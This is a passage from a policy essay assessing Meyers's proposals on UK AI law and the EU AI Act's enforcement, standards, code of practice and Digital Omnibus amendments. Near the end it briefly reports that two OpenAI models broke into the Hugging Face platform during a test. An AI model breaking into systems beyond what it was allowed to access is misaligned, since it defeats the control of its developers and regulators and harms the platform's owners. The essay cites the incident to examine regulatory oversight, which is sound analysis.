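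His essay makes an argument without measuring what companies do, and it does not separate models from uses. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. This is similar to the EU's approach and counts against the idea that only rules for models would spread.

### A higher and clearer threshold

Meyers wanted a British threshold that would cover only a handful of existing models and leave less to officials' discretion. He warned that the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations could catch many more. Two days before he published the article, Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. His warning was sound, as the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025.

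A higher threshold would not have solved the problem for long. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. In 2025, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would be trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

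Meyers's two aims therefore conflict. A fixed threshold is clear, but it soon covers more than a handful of models. To keep the group small, someone has to keep raising the threshold, and he did not want the Commission to have that kind of power.

Whether the group should stay small is also debatable. A model that is dangerous because of what it can do does not become safer when thirty other developers catch up. But a threshold that rises with the leading models makes more sense if the aim is to watch the newest and least understood capabilities.

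### Who should test the models

Labour wanted developers to test their own models, under independent oversight, and share the results with the AI Safety Institute. Meyers preferred this to the institute's practice of testing models itself. He argued that nobody yet knew how to test AI reliably, but that developers were likely to understand the risks better than a public body. Governments would also need fewer specialists, who were scarce, and companies could hand over less information about their models. He added that the American institute's mandate was also to supervise rather than test.

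The institutes developed differently. In August 2024 the American one signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models, and that autumn the two institutes tested a Claude model together before its release. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still runs its own tests. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) said that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan also said the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks.

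Meyers also made the EU's system sound more dependent on developers than it is. Developers do most of the testing, but Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can ask for access to the source code.

His argument about knowledge is a good reason for developers to run most of the tests but a poor one for leaving the checking to them, because a company that finds a serious fault just before a launch may lose money by reporting it. Public testers do not have that conflict of interest, but they need access to the model, which in Britain requires the developer's agreement.

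### What happened to the British law

More than two years after Labour's promise, Britain still had no law on the most powerful models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in the country's approach. The government had no statutory right of access to models and not enough power to stop a release, and developers did not have to report incidents. The committee valued the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary co-operation did not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. Meyers had made much the same criticism of voluntary commitments in July 2024. The committee recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

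On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new AI law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and that he opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials also worried that the institute could lose its early access to American systems because of a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

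Reynolds's fear is hard to reconcile with Meyers's view that developers want their models used everywhere. If developers already follow the EU's rules, similar British rules would give them little reason to leave. They are more likely to leave if Britain requires more than the EU does, such as independent tests before every release, because the British market is much smaller.

The British government's position on uses of AI is close to what Meyers recommended. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) describes oversight organised by sector.

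Ministers have also sought some new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment of 19 October 2026 was meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, a cybersecurity law could give Britain some of the powers over developers that Reynolds did not want in an AI law.

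## The December 2024 paper: enforcement, standards and the code of practice

*Implementing the AI Act* came out on 6 December 2024, five days after Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission took office promising simpler laws. The Act's text was final by then, so Meyers concentrated on who would enforce the law and how its general wording would become instructions companies could follow, both of which the Commission and national governments could still influence. He thought lawmakers had got some of the basics right.

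### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities do most of the supervision of AI systems. Each member-state must name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. It must also name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can order a firm to withdraw them. Other bodies only advise or co-ordinate. National representatives sit on the AI Board, independent experts on the scientific panel, and companies and civil society groups on the advisory forum.

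Meyers called this a "bewildering combination of authorities" and expected it to repeat a problem with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities interpret differently. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month but kept it available in other EU countries, where the same law applied. The AI Act adds another source of inconsistency because governments can choose different kinds of authority. A data protection agency and a product-safety regulator may disagree about which risks are acceptable.

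He also expected "turf wars" within countries. Under the Act, a sector's existing market surveillance authority also supervises AI in that sector by default. This is convenient for a firm that makes only toys, but harder for one whose product spans several sectors.

Suppose a health insurer sells a policy that comes with a wristband. One AI function detects irregular heartbeats, and another uses the readings to set the customer's premium. The first makes the wristband a medical device, so the medical-device authority supervises it. The second prices health insurance, a use on the high-risk list, so the insurance supervisor is responsible for it.

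Tests then show that the sensor misses more irregular heartbeats in people with darker skin. The medical-device authority might accept the fault if the firm adds a clear warning, because the wristband still helps many patients. The insurance supervisor might refuse, because the fault makes premiums depend on skin colour. If the insurer retrains the detector to satisfy the supervisor, the wristband may need a new conformity assessment as a medical device. Article 74 requires member-states to help such authorities co-ordinate, but it sets no deadline for settling disputes.

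Meyers proposed that governments either centralise enforcement, as Spain planned to do, or create a quick way to resolve inconsistent decisions. A single agency would end the argument over the wristband, though it would need staff who understood both heart monitors and insurance. Differences between countries would remain. Under the Act, if one country restricts a system and another objects within three months, the Commission normally has to decide within six months of being notified, which is a long wait for a small firm with one product.

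Spain's plan was also less centralised than it looked. It set up a dedicated AI supervision agency, but a draft law of March 2025 gave some of the work to the data protection authority, the central bank and the insurance supervisor. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency as the main market surveillance authority and left finance to the financial supervisors, while Ireland named 15 authorities.

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member-states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Participants from companies and civil society groups in Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, complained of fragmented responsibilities and of having nobody to ask for guidance, although most supported the Act's aims. The study drew on only 15 interviews and a workshop,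 so it cannot show how common these problems are. Meyers was right that governments would choose very different authorities, but it will not be clear whether those authorities will also reach different decisions until the high-risk duties apply.

### Broad outcomes and harmonised standards

Meyers praised the Act for setting outcomes and leaving the methods to companies. Providers of models with systemic risk must "mitigate" the risks, not eliminate them. Providers of high-risk systems must address only the risks they can reasonably reduce or remove, and only until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The accuracy of these systems must be "appropriate". A fixed accuracy figure could be unattainable for one product and too easy for another. The word "appropriate" also allows regulators to expect more as the technology improves.

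A firm cannot be sure in advance how much it must do to comply, so the Act relies on harmonised standards. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write them, and committees with many industry members do the drafting. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the standard is then presumed to comply. An authority can still challenge the firm, but has to prove that the system breaks the law. A firm that uses its own method has to show that the method meets the Act's requirements.

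Meyers called this co-regulation and thought it gave both sides a reason to co-operate. Regulators benefit from companies' knowledge of their own systems. Companies have an incentive to propose serious standards, because the Commission can reject weak ones and leave the companies without the presumption.

He wanted the committees to admit non-European firms, which build most of the largest models. Their participation would make the standards more credible and give the firms less reason to complain to their governments. It could also help European standards spread, and he noted that 81 per cent of CENELEC's standards are identical to global ones. That figure is weak evidence about AI, because CENELEC mostly deals with electrical equipment, and few standards for such equipment have to protect fundamental rights.

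In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung see industry's influence as the main weakness of the arrangement. Large companies can afford to send experts to standards committees, while most campaign groups lack the money and experience. Parliament and the member-states have no veto over a standard, and the Commission can do little more than accept or refuse it. The engineers who write standards also rarely know human rights law.

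Software that ranks job applicants might wrongly reject 6 per cent of qualified women but only 4 per cent of qualified men. Engineers can write a standard for measuring that gap, but whether the gap is acceptable depends on its cause, the needs of the job and the employer's alternatives. Courts settle such questions case by case, and Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone can turn such judgements into a general technical test.

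They also object that most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Their evidence includes Derek Larson and Sara Jordan's comparison of toy safety in the EU and the US. European manufacturers may certify their own toys, while American law requires independent tests. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, though part of this difference may come from how actively the authorities look for dangerous toys.

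Certification by an outside body does not guarantee that a product is safe either. A reputable German body certified breast implants made by the French company PIP, which contained industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France alone received them. The certifier had to audit the company's quality management but did not have to inspect the implants. An independent assessment of AI would have the same weakness if the assessor read the documents without testing the system.

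The case for industry-led standards is strongest for matters that engineers can measure, such as accuracy, logging and protection against cyberattack. Authorities and courts are better placed to decide whether a discriminatory effect is lawful. That division is harder to maintain because a firm that has followed the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

Meyers doubted that the standards bodies would meet their deadline of April 2025, and they missed both that date and a later one in August. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, they published one harmonised standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. That standard covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems, so it deals with internal procedures, the kind of control that Smuha and Yeung trust least. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose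 models.

### How the code of practice was written

The code of practice was meant to fill that gap temporarily, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of compliance.

The AI Office first planned to write the code mostly with model providers, in private. After strong criticism, it opened the process to nearly a thousand participants. Meyers thought it was sensible to abandon the first plan but feared that the new process was too large for the few months available. He worried that drafters might include untested ideas or bring back provisions that lawmakers had not agreed on. He wanted a short code that turned each duty in the Act into specific measures and ways to judge performance, without "nice to haves". The draft he had seen linked each part clearly to the Act.

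He also worried that academics were leading the work "rather than technical experts". The contrast is misleading because the academics included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

Meyers was harsher in his 2025 article for the journal *Intereconomics*, which he wrote after moving to the Centre on Regulation in Europe and before the final code came out. He called the code a "cautionary tale" about abandoning genuine co-regulation. In his reading of the Act, providers and national regulators should have been the main drafters, with the AI Office only approving the result. Six months earlier, however, he had welcomed the AI Office's decision to drop a fairly similar process.

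Article 56 partly supports him. It allows the AI Office to invite providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, and adds that civil society, academics and others "may support the process". This gives providers and authorities a more prominent role, but does not limit how much the AI Office may listen to everyone else.

There were good reasons to listen, because the code helps determine which dangers developers look for, and those dangers affect more people than the developers' customers. Companies also had influence. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) cites a report by Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and dedicated workshops.

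Lazaro Cabrera (2025), who works for the digital rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, complained in *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* that drafters had weakened protections for fundamental rights. She rejected their justification that other laws already covered those rights. Meyers noted that companies found the drafts unrealistic, while others thought so much detail would encourage box-ticking.

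In December 2024 he had said that the Act reflected the EU's precautionary approach to risk, but in his 2025 article he placed it between an excessively precautionary approach and the "techno-libertarian" one in the United States. He also put more emphasis on predictability, because AI companies need large investments long before they make a profit. He now suggested that the AI Office might have to be much more assertive and issue guidelines before national practices diverged, since co-ordination under the GDPR had taken so long to work.

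### What the code requires and who signed it

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the rules for models took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a company must write a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, give the AI Office a report on each model and report serious incidents by set deadlines. It must also let outside evaluators test a new model, unless the model is about as safe as one that already complies.

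The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives an idea of the detail involved. It covers just one of the code's commitments, with a legal analysis and a checklist. Under that commitment, a company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

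On systemic risks, Article 55 of the Act requires only that providers assess and mitigate them. Naming the people responsible puts that duty in practical terms, as Meyers wanted. A healthy risk culture is harder to measure and closer to a "nice to have". The requirement for outside evaluators is the clearest addition, because Article 55 requires testing but not by outsiders.

The drafters also removed a good deal, and Torchio and Goodger regretted the loss of whistleblower protections. The two also criticised the rule that companies need to give regulators full reports only when they release a model, because a dangerous capability may be harder to contain by then. Still, they judged the final text an acceptable compromise.

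Most large developers agreed to follow the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code went far beyond the Act. Meyers had anticipated this complaint. He had also feared that industry in general would see the code as less legitimate, but the list of signatories suggests that it did not.

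Refusing to sign the code of practice may make less difference than it seems. The AI Office could enforce the rules for models from 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, inferred in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected them either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, all providers are now measured against the code, and anything it adds to the law also affects companies that did not sign.

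The AI Office has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Meyers had worried about a shortage of AI skills mainly in national regulators, but the shortage is at least as serious at the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models.

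### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed the duties for uses on the high-risk list until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. For the insurer's wristband, the rules on pricing will therefore apply eight months before the rules on detecting irregular heartbeats.

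The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay, which are that the standards were late and that countries were late in setting up their national authorities. Meyers had predicted that the standards would be late. He had worried that the authorities would be inconsistent, but the more immediate problem was that many did not yet exist. The delay spared firms from having to comply without standards, but it did little for the predictability he wanted, since a company that had prepared for August 2026 learned only in the last weeks before the deadline that it had more time.

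The amendment also centralised some enforcement. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Some exceptions apply, for instance where a sector has its own supervisor. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

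This goes some way towards the stronger AI Office that Meyers had called for. OpenAI can deal with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model behind it, but a firm like the contract-drafting company in Ghent remains under national supervision and may face different interpretations of the Act in every country where it sells. The companies that gain most from a single regulator are large and mostly American, although Meyers wanted consistent rules chiefly so that innovative firms could grow across Europe.

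Several other changes make compliance easier. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it as the original Act required. Member-states have until August 2027 to set up a regulatory sandbox. The Commission must identify product laws that already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit overlapping duties.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and still thought the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were excessive. Meyers had expected this a year earlier, writing that the real burden lay in the Act's substantive requirements and that these did not seem open to debate.

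Lazaro Cabrera had feared the opposite, that simplification would become deregulation. One of her examples was that providers decide for themselves whether an Article 6 exemption applies. The final amendment shortened the entry that a provider using an exemption has to make in the EU's public database but kept the duty to register. It also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The main loss for people affected by high-risk systems is that they will wait 12 to 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

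### American pressure

Meyers warned that President Trump would be less tolerant than his predecessor of European rules for American companies, and more willing to retaliate. He advised the EU to treat those companies fairly and secure their co-operation, so that they would have less reason to ask Washington for help.

The pressure soon came, as American officials tried to influence the discussions on the code in the spring of 2025, Torchio and Goodger recount. The sharpest dispute concerned a case that Meyers had singled out, the Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Later that month, the United States barred entry to four campaigners and to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen that law.

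His remedy worked better with American companies than with the US government. Most of the large developers signed the code, but the Trump administration continued to oppose international regulation of AI. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October 2026 that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security.

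It is hard to tell how much the pressure affected the Act itself. The reasons given for postponing the high-risk duties were European, and European companies had also asked for more time. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to the large American developers, took effect on schedule.
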